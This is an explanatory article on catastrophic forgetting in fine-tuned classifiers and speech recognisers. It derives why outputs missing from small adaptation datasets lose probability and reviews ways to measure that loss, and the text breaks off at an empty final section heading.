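# Catastrophic forgetting when fine-tuning on small datasets: why rare outputs are pushed towards zero and how it is measured

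## Background: pretrained networks, small datasets and outputs that never appear

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on tasks it could already do, after further training on new data. One form affects networks that pick an answer from a fixed list, such as speech sounds, image classes or words. If the new dataset is small, many of the possible answers never appear in it. Training on it tends to lower their probabilities, sometimes so far that the network stops giving those answers. This is common because engineers build many specialised systems by taking a network already trained on a very large dataset and training it a little further on a small one.

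Adapting a speech recogniser to one speaker is a typical case. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) adapted Whisper, OpenAI's general-purpose recogniser, to the voice of Condado, who has cerebral palsy and whose speech strangers find hard to follow. OpenAI had trained the larger of the two versions they used on about 5 million hours of audio. Condado and Lobo had 765 recordings totalling 3 hours and 22 minutes. On 100 new sentences, the word error rate (wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken) fell from 30.4% to 12.4%. Condado spoke all the test sentences, so the test didn't measure whether the recogniser got worse on other voices.

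### From features to probabilities

The parts of such a system are easier to see in an older speech recogniser. *Maximum a Posteriori Adaptation of Network Parameters in Deep Models* (Huang, Siniscalchi and colleagues, 2015) uses a network that labels speech one short slice, or frame, at a time. Its input is 759 numbers describing a window of 11 frames. These pass through six hidden layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. The last hidden layer produces 216 numbers, called features, which describe the sound compactly. The final layer identifies the sound from these features.

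That final layer, the output layer, computes a raw score, or logit, for each of 2,022 senones. A senone is roughly the beginning, middle or end of a speech sound with particular neighbours, so the "t" in "stop" and the "t" in "top" can have different senones. The output layer has one weight vector per senone and computes that senone's logit by multiplying each feature by the matching weight and adding up the products.

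Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a network has only three outputs, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If training raises only the first logit, to 3, the probabilities become 84%, 11% and 4%. The second and third outputs lose more than half their probability, even though their logits haven't changed, because the probabilities must sum to one.

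Training needs a measure of error. For each frame, an existing recogniser lines up the recording with its transcript and picks one senone as the correct answer. The target is then 1 for that senone and 0 for the other 2,021. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. If the first output is correct in the small example above, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.17 nats as its probability rises from 67% to 84%. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms; one nat more means a probability about 2.7 times smaller.)

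Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of examples. Pretraining applies this procedure to a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning, which speech engineers usually call adaptation, starts from the pretrained weights and continues on a smaller dataset.

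This was less of a concern in earlier speech recognisers, which described each senone with its own set of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. One standard adaptation method moved the centre of each distribution towards the new speaker's data, and moved it further when there was more data. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (Bell, Fainberg and colleagues, 2020), an overview of the field, points out that under this method a distribution with no new data keeps its old parameters. In a softmax network, by contrast, the senones share the hidden layers and compete for the same probability, so a recording of one sound can alter the scores of all the others.

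### Why a small dataset leaves outputs out

Speaker adaptation nearly always has to work with little data. Huang and colleagues, for example, had 40 sentences per speaker. A dataset this small can miss some outputs entirely. If an output has true rate r, meaning that it is the correct answer in a fraction r of all cases, the chance that one random example has a different answer is 1 − r. The chance that the output never appears in N independent examples is therefore (1 − r)^N.

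If an output is correct once in a thousand cases, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 examples is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that it appears exactly once is also about 37%, and the chance that it appears at least twice is about 26%. For a 95% chance of including an output with rate r at least once, a dataset needs about 3/r examples. That is about 3,000 for this output and about 3 million for one that is correct once in a million cases.

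If all 2,022 senones were equally common, 1,000 independent examples would still miss about 1,230 of them on average. Any unevenness raises the expected number of missing senones, and real speech is uneven. Its frames are not independent either. Forty sentences contain many thousands of frames, but neighbouring frames mostly belong to the same sound, so they cover far fewer senones than the same number of independent frames would. Huang, Siniscalchi and colleagues report in *Rapid Adaptation for Deep Neural Networks through Multi-Task Learning* that when adaptation data is limited, most senones are usually seen rarely or not at all.

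The problem is worse for words because their distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few words are very common and a great many are very rare. For example, if 10,000 equally rare words together make up 1% of all text, each occurs on average once per million words. A dataset of 10,000 words will contain about 100 occurrences of these rare words, so it can include at most about 100 of the 10,000. Each rare word has a 99% chance of being absent. It is practically certain that at least 9,000 will be missing, though chance determines which ones.

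Language models, whose outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), show signs of this. In the fine-tuning runs of *A Deafening Silence* (2026), between 74% and 86% of the weights in the output layer had very small gradients. This would be expected if most of the vocabulary rarely or never appeared in the new data, although the percentages are not a count of absent tokens.

The absence of an output from a small dataset is weak evidence that the output is unnecessary. A speaker who doesn't use a sound in 40 sentences may well use it in the next one. Only probability on the answers in the dataset lowers the cross-entropy loss. Probability on a missing output doesn't, whether the speaker never uses that output or the recording session was too short to include it.

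### The history of the term

The term "catastrophic forgetting" is older than this problem and covers much more. It is usually credited to two papers, from 1989 and 1990. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviewed them and the decade of work that followed. "Connectionist" was then the usual word for neural-network models of the mind.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the 17 single-digit addition facts involving one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. Once the network had mastered these, they trained it on the 17 facts involving two. Within one to five rounds, correct answers on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right. People also forget old material when they learn new material that conflicts with it, but in the word-list experiments French cites,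 they forgot gradually.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks on items one after another and likewise found that they rapidly lost well-learned material. French attributes such results to storing everything in a single set of weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise from old cases to new ones, but it also lets new training overwrite old knowledge.

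In the addition experiment, unlike the speech case, almost all the old answers still appeared as correct answers during the new training. The answers to the ones facts run from 2 to 10 and the answers to the twos facts from 3 to 11, so only the answer 2 was missing. The network lost the link between particular questions and particular answers, and missing outputs can explain very little of that loss.

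French also records an early sign that a network's answers can overstate how much it has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten, and often it relearned very quickly. Much of the old knowledge must therefore have remained in some form, although later work found cases in which it had not.

Forgetting in the broad sense is still a problem. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes today's deep networks as almost completely unable to keep learning without it. *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Whisper to translate rare words improved the translations, but Chinese speech recognition collapsed entirely. *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a milder example, in which a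 recogniser adapted to banking conversations with paired audio and text got better at those conversations and worse on the material of its original training. Missing outputs are only one possible cause of such results. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that decades of study have not produced a unified definition of forgetting.

### The narrower claim

In a 2015 paper on speaker adaptation, Huang and colleagues wrote that the probabilities of unobserved and scarcely seen senones are "often pushed towards zero during adaptation", and they called this catastrophic forgetting, citing French. Their explanation is that every frame changes the network's weights, whichever senone the frame belongs to. If a senone is never the correct answer, every frame pushes its probability down. If it is correct in only two or three frames, those frames push its probability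 up, but thousands of others can push it down.

The idea predates 2015. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier method by Gemello and others that alters the training targets to protect labels missing from the adaptation data. Huang and colleagues did not test the claim directly. They make it in their introduction as a reason for wanting a better method, and they report word error rates from their experiments, not senone probabilities. The claim is therefore best read as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism.

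A low probability is not an error in itself. When the speaker says "s", the probability of "oy" should be close to zero, and lowering it further during adaptation does no harm. Adaptation on recordings without "oy" is harmful if the network then no longer ranks "oy" first when the speaker says it.

### Three losses under one name

Even then, networks in quite different states can give the same wrong answer. For example, a simplified recogniser whose outputs are whole sounds might be adapted on recordings that contain "sh" but neither the "zh" in "measure" nor the "oy" in "boy". The speaker then says "measure", and the recogniser picks "sh".

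One possibility is that the network has only stopped choosing "zh". If the logits are 5 for "sh", 3 for "zh" and −2 for "oy", the network still ranks "zh" far above "oy", the other unobserved sound, but both have fallen relative to the sounds in the adaptation data. Adding 3 to the logit of every unobserved output would make "zh" the top choice again, at 6 against 5 for "sh". *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of image classifiers that learn their classes in batches, lists this kind of imbalance as a separate cause of forgetting, because scores learned at different times are not comparable and the network usually picks the most recent classes.

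The unobserved outputs may instead have become confused with each other. If "zh" is correct but now scores 1 while "oy" scores 2, adding the same constant to both still leaves "oy" ahead. The weight vectors in the output layer no longer fit the features, and fixing them would require retraining on examples of the missing sounds. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) separates this from the first kind of loss by splitting a classifier's decision into two steps. The network has to place an image either among the classes in the fine-tuning data or among the absent ones, and pick the right class within that group. Either step can fail while the other still works.

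In the most serious case, the features no longer contain the information needed to tell two sounds apart. If the hidden layers have changed so much that "zh" and "sh" produce the same 216 numbers, any output layer will give the two sounds the same scores. No correction at the output can restore the difference, so the hidden layers would have to learn it again.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call forgetting shallow if a new linear output layer, trained on the network's frozen features, can recover the old accuracy, and deep if the features no longer separate the classes. Shallow forgetting includes both lowered scores for unobserved outputs and confusion among them, provided that the features are intact. The extent of deep forgetting may depend on the pretrained network as well as on the new data. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic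 Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) argue that training a network with entangled features on one part of the input disrupts the rest, and that networks with better-organised features forget substantially less under the same fine-tuning procedure.

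## How the training loss lowers the probability of an unobserved output

The fate of a missing output during fine-tuning depends on how the cross-entropy loss responds to each logit. If y is the correct output for an example and z_1, z_2 and so on are the logits, the loss on that example is

L = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

The logarithm contains every logit, and its derivative with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability p_k. The term −z_y adds −1 to the derivative for the correct output and nothing for the others. The derivative of the loss is therefore p_k − 1 for the correct output and p_k for every other output.

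Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so if training could change the logits directly, a step of size η would raise the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lower every other logit by ηp_k. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so every example pushes an unobserved output down. Guo, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning*, draw this conclusion for image classifiers that learn new classes without the old data, and they expect such classifiers to favour the new classes as a result.

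*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes how each wrong class moves away in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely wrong classes move most. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), which studies the same update in reinforcement learning, notes that the changes always sum to zero across the outputs.

One step with η = 1 on the three-output network with logits 2, 1 and 0, where the first output is correct, gives these numbers:

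| Output | Probability before | Change in logit | New logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.665 | +0.335 | 2.335 | 0.773 |
| Second | 0.245 | −0.245 | 0.755 | 0.159 |
| Third | 0.090 | −0.090 | −0.090 | 0.068 |

The third output loses 24% of its probability. The fall in its own logit would by itself lower the probability by about 9%. The rest of the loss comes from the softmax denominator, which grows from 11.1 to 13.4 because the correct output's logit has risen.

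An output's probability can rise at first even as its logit falls. Suppose the network gives 5% to the correct output, 90% to a wrong one and 5% to a third that never appears in the data. One step of size 1 lowers the third output's logit by 0.05, but its probability rises to almost 9% because the wrong output's logit falls much further. Such gains are temporary, because the missing outputs also lose probability once the network has learned to give the observed answers.

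In a language model, the training loss pushes down the probability of every token in the vocabulary except the observed one. *A Deafening Silence* compares the output layer with the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when the model reads it. A token's input embedding gets a gradient only when the token occurs in the text. In five models with separate input and output tables, between 35% and 51% of the input weights had received no gradient by the end of training, while every weight in the output layer had received some.

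### Where the push ends

Training pushes the probability of an output that appears a few times both up and down, and settles where the pushes balance. This is easiest to see in the biases, the constants that the output layer adds to the logits whatever the input is. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the bias of output k is the average of p_k over the training examples, minus the fraction of examples in which k is the correct answer. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so the network's average predicted probability for each output equals that output's share of the data. In their lecture slides *Logistic regression*, Gatterbauer and Aslam (2024) call conditions of this type balance equations and derive the softmax from them.

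Suppose the true rate of an output is 1%, and the pretrained network gives it an average probability of 1%. If it is the correct answer in only one of 1,000 fine-tuning examples, its average probability at the new optimum is 0.1%. With independent sampling, a count of one or zero would occur in only about five of every 10,000 such datasets. In speech, a count this low can easily occur, because 1,000 neighbouring frames cover only about ten seconds of talk.

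If the output never appears, the balance would require its average probability to be exactly zero, which no finite bias can achieve. Lowering the bias always reduces the loss a little more, so the optimum is at minus infinity.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves a related result for training data that contains every output. If a linear softmax classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss towards zero while the weights grow without limit. When an output is missing from the data, its bias has no finite optimum even if the observed classes can't be separated.

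The balance condition also shows that the loss isn't biased against rare outputs as a group. Of the outputs with a true rate of 0.1%, 37% are missing from 1,000 independent examples and have a target of zero. Those that appear once have the right target, and those that appear more often have a target at least double the true rate. The average over the group is still 0.1%. The error arises because a small sample replaces a fairly good estimate of each rate with a very noisy one. The noise is worst at a count of zero, which is consistent with a true rate of one in 2,000 or one in a billion.

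Adding a few old examples doesn't necessarily restore the balance between upward and downward pushes. Guo and colleagues measured both in an image classifier that learned 100 classes in ten groups, with ten new examples and ten stored old ones in each training step. The downward pushes on the old classes still outweighed the upward ones, and the gap tended to widen as more groups were added, because the ten old examples in each step had to cover more classes.

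### How fast the probability falls

An optimum at minus infinity matters only if training gets anywhere near it. The simplest case to solve has biases and nothing else, so that the network gives the same probabilities for every input. Let p be the probability of a single missing output, p0 its starting value, and t the step size multiplied by the number of steps. In a short time dt, the missing output's logit falls by p·dt. If the remaining probability is spread over many observed outputs that already have roughly the right proportions, their logits hardly move, and the logarithm of p falls by nearly the same amount as the logit. This gives

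dp/dt = −p², with the solution p(t) = p0 / (1 + p0·t)

An output that starts at a probability of 0.01 falls to 0.005 at t = 100 and about 0.0009 at t = 1,000. The fall slows because the push is proportional to the remaining probability.

| Starting probability | At t = 100 | At t = 1,000 | At t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.00099 | 0.00010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.00091 | 0.00010 |
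| 0.001 | 0.00091 | 0.00050 | 0.00009 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |

The probabilities of outputs that were once common fall furthest. At t = 10,000, a missing output that began at 10% has nearly the same probability as one that began at 0.1%, and both are close to 1/t. The biases have lost almost all of the hundredfold difference learned in pretraining. The probability of an output that began at one in 100,000 has barely changed.

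Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, solve a closely related case exactly. They start with d equally likely outputs, of which k are equally common in the data and the others never occur. The gap Δ between the logit of an observed output and that of a missing one then satisfies

(k²/d)(exp(Δ) − 1) + (k(d − k)/d)Δ = t

When one of 100 outputs is missing, its probability starts at 0.01 and falls to about 0.0009 at t = 1,000, where the gap is 2.41. This agrees with the simpler formula. Late in training, the gap grows like the logarithm of t, and the total probability of the missing outputs shrinks like 1/t.

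Zucchet and colleagues studied how slowly a model learns to spread its probability correctly. They did not study forgetting, but the dynamics are the same. They also tested the theory on a softmax layer with 256 outputs learning many different inputs at once. The error approached the predicted 1/t decline when the layer had spare capacity, but the theory no longer described the training when there were too many inputs for the layer to store.

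Their analysis also covers random sampling. Real training uses one correct answer at a time, which makes the logits of the observed outputs fluctuate around the smooth solution. To leading order, the logits of the unobserved outputs don't fluctuate, because the sampled answer is never one of them and every step therefore pushes their logits in the same direction.

The law p0/(1 + p0·t) assumes that no single observed output holds nearly all the probability and that the steps are small. If one observed output does hold nearly all of it, that output's logit rises about as fast as the unobserved output's logit falls. The decline is then twice as fast, and 0.01 becomes about 0.0005 at t = 1,000. A single step of size 1,000 would lower the unobserved output's logit by 10 and take its probability from 0.01 to below one in a million, a much larger drop than the law gives for t = 1,000. Large steps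 may still fit the data well, and *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) analyses them for the same kind of softmax classifier. The law also doesn't hold for the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight.

With ordinary settings, the probability falls slowly when only the biases change. At a step size of 0.01, reaching t = 1,000 takes 100,000 steps, which is probably more than a small fine-tuning run has. Bias updates under plain gradient descent therefore can't explain a severe drop in probability after brief training. The weights that multiply the features can have a much larger effect.

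### Why look-alike inputs suffer most

If training changes the output layer's weight vectors but not the hidden layers, the features stay fixed. The logit of output k on an input x is a weighted sum of the features, the inner product of the weight vector w_k and the feature vector h(x). The gradient for w_k on a training example is the logit gradient multiplied by that example's feature vector. For an unobserved output this is p_k h(x), so each step subtracts a small multiple of every training example's feature vector from w_k.

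The effect on a new input x follows directly. If the loss adds up the examples in a batch, one step of size η changes the logit of the unobserved output by

Δz_k(x) = −η · Σ_i p_k(x_i) · (h(x_i) · h(x))

where the sum runs over the training examples x_i. (If the loss is an average, the sum is divided by the number of examples; a bias adds 1 to each inner product.) A training example thus does the most damage if the network gave it a high probability of being k and its features overlap strongly with those of the new input.

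In the recogniser adapted on "sh" but not on "zh" or "oy", suppose that all feature vectors have length 1 and that an "sh" frame has an inner product of 0.9 with a "zh" frame and 0.1 with an "oy" frame. On an "sh" frame, the network gives 85% to "sh", 10% to "zh" and 0.1% to "oy". One step on 100 "sh" frames with η = 0.1 lowers the "zh" logit on a true "zh" frame by 0.1 × 100 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.9. It lowers the "oy" logit on a true "oy" frame by 0.1 × 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.001, because both the probability and the inner product are smaller.

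Because "sh" was the correct answer, its logit also rises when the true sound is "zh", by 0.1 × 100 × 0.15 × 0.9 = 1.35. If "zh" had been ahead of "sh" by 2 logits, it is now behind by 0.25. Counting only these two sounds, the probability of the right answer drops from 88% to 44%, and more than half of the change comes from the rise of "sh". When the true sound is "oy", its lead over "sh" shrinks by about 0.15.

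Longer feature vectors strengthen these effects. If each of 216 features had a typical size of 1, the inner product of a vector with itself would be 216, and training would change the logits on similar inputs about 200 times faster than through the bias alone. In networks whose last hidden layer produces only positive numbers, inner products can't be negative, so the logit of a missing output falls on every input. If features can be negative, however, the logit may rise on inputs whose feature vectors point away from those of the training data.

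*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the general version of this calculation. It splits the effect of training on one example on the prediction for another into the gap between prediction and target, a measure of the two examples' similarity within the network, and a correction for the softmax. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a single large training step on a "4" barely changed the predictions for a "0", but it raised the probability of the answer "4" for a "9", which looks more like a "4".

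This effect built up over repeated steps and faded as the network approached convergence. Ren's training data contained nines, which presumably helped to correct the error. A fine-tuning set without nines would have no examples to counteract the effect. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same decomposition to track how training on uneven class frequencies changes the prediction for a fixed baseline image.

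When the hidden layers also train, the inner product of the features is replaced by a broader measure of similarity, based on how each weight in the network affects the logits of the two inputs. Errors on other outputs can then also change an output's logit. To raise "sh", training may shift the features in the direction of the "sh" weight vector, which also raises the logit of any other output whose weight vector points in a similar direction. This shift could raise the logit of "zh" even as the direct push lowers it. The gradient at the logit still pushes in only one direction, but the net change on a given input can be in either direction.

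The similarities change as the model's features change, so a calculation made at the start of fine-tuning gradually becomes less accurate. Ren found that the sizes of the similarities changed considerably during training, but their ranking stayed fairly stable for most of it. This gives some reason to expect the most similar inputs to remain the most affected, though the finding comes from small digit classifiers trained from scratch.

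### Gaussian mixtures and separate yes/no outputs

The older speech recognisers leave a unit's Gaussian distribution unchanged when it has no new data, because maximum-likelihood training fits each unit's distribution to that unit's own sounds. The parameters of "zh" don't appear in the likelihood of an "sh" frame, so the gradient for "zh" on that frame is exactly zero. Gemello, Mana and colleagues note in *Linear Hidden Transformations for Adaptation of Hybrid ANN/HMM Models* that a unit without data may still move along with similar units if the system shares its adjustments between them. In a neural network, a unit without data has a target of zero on every frame, and they argue that adaptation can therefore destroy behaviour that had been correct.

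A unit can still be missed even if its own model doesn't change. A Gaussian recogniser picks the best-scoring unit, so if "sh" moves towards the new speaker's voice while "zh" stays where it was, "sh" may win frames that belong to "zh". A unit also needs an earlier model to fall back on. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) fits a Gaussian classifier from scratch, and on a dataset of questions with 64 labelled examples the program crashed because one class was missing from part of the data and so had no mean. The fix gives an absent class the overall mean and a minimum prior probability of one in a million. Its log prior is then about 12 nats lower than that of a class that makes up a fifth of the data, so re-estimating class frequencies from a small sample can suppress a class in a generative model too.

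Some networks replace the softmax with a separate yes/no decision for each output, using the sigmoid function, which computes each probability from that output's logit alone. Raising "sh" then no longer lowers "zh" through a shared denominator. But if the training data labels every absent output "no", the gradient is still p_k, and small probabilities follow the same decay law. The push towards zero therefore comes from the target of zero, and the softmax adds to it. With separate outputs, an engineer can leave the unlabelled ones out of the loss, in which case their own weights get no gradient.

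Object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image, can be used to test how much this push matters. During fine-tuning on a narrow set of classes, a detector treats everything unlabelled as background. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how many objects outside the new classes still got a box afterwards. The number fell in all four detector designs, but in the two where they measured the push towards background, it accounted for less than half of the drop. In a separate comparison of 752 object categories, fewer objects got a box after fine-tuning in categories the pretrained detectors had learned, and more did in categories they had never learned. A push proportional to existing probability is consistent with the decreases but doesn't explain the increases, so other changes must also have contributed.

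### When the push is right

A network is right to lower an output's probability when that output really has become rarer. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) treats the biases of a language model as a probability distribution that ignores context, and points out that the best such distribution matches the frequency of each word. A model that moves from general text to medical records should adjust these probabilities, because some everyday words are rarer in the records and keeping their old probabilities would make its predictions worse.

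Whether an absence is evidence of such a change depends on how often the output should have appeared. If the old rate predicts 0.5 occurrences in the new dataset, there is a 61% chance of seeing none, so the absence is almost no evidence of a change. If it predicts 50 occurrences in independent examples, chance can't plausibly explain the absence. An output missing from 1,000 independent examples could plausibly have any rate up to about 0.3%, at which there is a 5% chance of seeing none. So the data would justify lowering a probability of 1% to 0.3%. Under the decay law, the probability reaches 0.3% at t = 233 and keeps falling for as long as training continues, although the evidence hasn't changed.

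The independence assumption probably doesn't hold for most small datasets. When a speaker reads 40 prepared sentences, the script determines how often each sound occurs, and those rates may differ from the ones in the speaker's own conversation. Even a large sample can give the wrong rates for the system's later use.

Lowering the probability of outputs that are present but rare in the training data can do considerable harm. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) fine-tuned models that process images and text on data with very uneven class sizes, then gradually removed the contribution of fine-tuning from the models' computation. Recall on the rare classes, the share of their images that the model labelled correctly, rose from 67.9% to 89.2% on food photographs and from 34.3% to 77.7% on aircraft. Recall doesn't depend on how common a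 class is, so these figures show the harm to rare classes but not whether the lower probabilities would improve overall results in a setting where those classes really were rare.

Fine-tuning makes the wrong correction even when an output really has become rarer. Suppose "zh" becomes ten times rarer but sounds the same as before. By Bayes' rule, its odds against the other sounds should fall by a factor of about ten on every input, which means subtracting 2.3 from its logit and leaving the feature weights unchanged. A recogniser that gave a clear "zh" a probability of 99% would then still give it 91%. Fine-tuning also changes the feature weights, and it lowers "zh" most on the inputs that resemble the new data. In the example with "sh", a single step reversed the decision on a "zh" that the network had classified correctly.

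## How the loss of rare outputs is measured

Engineers usually evaluate a fine-tuned network on validation data, a part of the new dataset that they keep out of training. An output that never occurs in the dataset can't occur in the validation data either, so the validation score doesn't measure whether the network can still produce it. If anything, suppressing such outputs improves the score a little, because the probability they lose goes to outputs that do occur.

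Stopping training early doesn't prevent forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned language models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on small amounts of specialised text. The loss on held-out text from the new domain fell, then rose as the models memorised the training set. The loss on the pretraining data typically rose from the start. The researchers kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest loss on the held-out text, a common rule that guards against overfitting, but the model had already been forgetting before that point.

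### Averages that hide the loss

A test set that covers all the old outputs can still give a misleading score. Suppose that fine-tuning changes a network's accuracy as follows:

| Correct answer is | Share of test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| an observed output | 95% | 81% | 86% |
| an unobserved output | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| any output | 100% | 79.95% | 81.95% |

Out of 10,000 items, the network gains 475 correct answers on observed outputs and loses 275 on unobserved ones. Overall accuracy rises by two percentage points, but only 25 of the 300 correct answers on unobserved outputs remain. The same pattern occurs in real systems. In one set of image tests by Mai and colleagues, overall accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.8% while accuracy on the absent classes fell from 57.4% to 39.1%.

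One remedy is to compute the recall of each output separately and average over outputs instead of items. If 20 of 100 outputs are unobserved, and the recalls in each group average to the accuracies in the table, this average falls from 76.8% to 69.8%. Which average is more useful depends on the purpose. The average over items estimates how often the network will be right if future cases resemble the test set. The average over outputs gives every output the same weight, however rarely it comes up.

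The measured recall of a single rare output is noisy. With ten test items and a true recall of 60%, its standard error is about 15 percentage points. Pooling 20 such outputs reduces the standard error to about 3.5 points, so a small test set can support comparisons between groups of outputs but rarely between individual ones.

Gains can also cancel losses inside a group. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and separately count the reverse.

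On multiple-choice tests some of these changes come from guessing. Two models that answer yes/no questions at random will differ in this way on 25% of the questions, though neither had anything to forget. With k options, accuracy a before training and a′ afterwards, Harmon and colleagues subtract

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

where the first factor is the estimated share of lucky guesses before training. The second factor treats those questions as no harder than the rest, which probably makes the correction too small. A model that knows 60% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the others will score 70%. If it takes the test again with the same knowledge and fresh guesses, 7.5% of the questions will go from right to wrong, and the formula subtracts only 3%. Testing the pretrained model twice would give a direct estimate of these chance changes.

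### Right among all outputs, or only among the missing ones

A low score on unobserved outputs doesn't show what went wrong. The usual way to find out comes from zero-shot learning, where a classifier must recognise classes from descriptions because it has no labelled images of them. Researchers used to test such classifiers only on unseen classes, and let them choose only among those. In *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) let them choose seen classes as well. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, ten of them unseen, one classifier's accuracy on the unseen animals was 73.4% when it chose among those ten and 0.4% when it chose among all 50.

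The same two measurements work for fine-tuning. Both use the test items whose correct answer is an unobserved output. The first accuracy is the share of these items on which the correct output has the highest logit of all the outputs. The second is the share on which it has the highest logit among the unobserved outputs only. Any item counted as correct by the first measurement is also counted as correct by the second, so the first accuracy can't exceed the second.

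If the network in the table, which has 5% accuracy among all outputs, scores 68% among only the unobserved ones, then on 63% of the items the right output ranks first within that group but an observed output scores higher. On the remaining 32%, another unobserved output scores higher than the right one. Adding a constant to all the unobserved logits could recover at most the 63%. The restricted test is also easier, because random guessing among 20 outputs is right 5% of the time, so the 68% should be compared with the pretrained network's score on the same restricted test.

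The softmax probability splits in the same way. If U is the set of unobserved outputs and k is one of them,

p(k) = P(U) × p(k | U)

P(U), the probability that the answer belongs to the unobserved group U, is the sum of exp(z_j) over the outputs in U divided by the sum over all outputs. The probability of an output k in U is P(U) multiplied by the probability of k within the group, which is exp(z_k) divided by the sum over U. The negative logarithm of this product is a sum, so the loss on each item has one part for the probability of the group and one for the probability of k within it.

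The simplified recogniser illustrates the difference when it is given a "zh" after adaptation on data without "zh" or "oy". The logit of "sh" is 5 in both rows below.

| Logits of "zh" and "oy" | P(U) | p("zh" given U) | Loss from the group | Loss within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 | 0.120 | 0.993 | 2.12 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 1 and 2 | 0.064 | 0.269 | 2.75 nats | 1.31 nats |

Adding the same constant to the logits of "zh" and "oy" changes only P(U). This can remove almost all of the loss in the first row, but in the second row 1.31 nats would remain and the recogniser would answer "oy".

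When there are many outputs, the unobserved ones can hold most of the probability even though the network's top choice is an observed one. For example, if 20 unobserved outputs have 3% each and one observed output has 40%, the unobserved group holds 60% of the probability, but the network still picks the observed output. Accuracies are therefore worth reporting alongside probabilities. Neither measure shows whether the network's features still separate the unobserved outputs when the existing output layer fails to. Testing that requires training a new output layer or probing the hidden layers in another way.

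### The seen-unseen curve

Chao and colleagues also measured how the balance between observed and unobserved outputs affects accuracy. In the fine-tuning version, the tester adds a constant γ to the logit of every unobserved output, then measures accuracy separately on items whose correct output was observed and items whose correct output was not. The model chooses among all outputs in both cases. Repeating this for many values of γ gives the seen-unseen curve.

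When γ is very negative, the network never picks an unobserved output. Its accuracy on items whose correct output is unobserved is therefore zero, and its accuracy on the rest is what it would score by choosing among observed outputs only. When γ is very large, the reverse happens and the network picks only unobserved outputs. A curve that stays high between these ends means the network can recognise many unobserved outputs without getting many observed ones wrong.

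The tester can run the network once and reuse its logits for every γ. For each item, the network's answer switches groups when γ equals the highest observed logit minus the highest unobserved logit. In the first row of the "zh" example, this difference is 5 − 3 = 2, so any γ above 2 corrects the answer.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number. The area is the chance that some single value of γ would make the network right on two random items, one from each group. It can't exceed the product of the accuracies at the two ends of the curve, so a network that scores 88% within the observed group and 68% within the unobserved group has an area of at most 0.60.

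A large area shows what a well-chosen γ could achieve, but the network is normally used with γ = 0, where it may still miss nearly every unobserved output. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), describes the network as it is normally used. In the 10,000-item example, it falls from 69% to 9%. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) argues that the harmonic mean makes comparisons unfair because it reflects one fixed degree of bias, which differs between methods. That is a good reason to compare training methods by area, but anyone deciding whether to deploy a network also needs the accuracies at γ = 0.

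### Loss on old text

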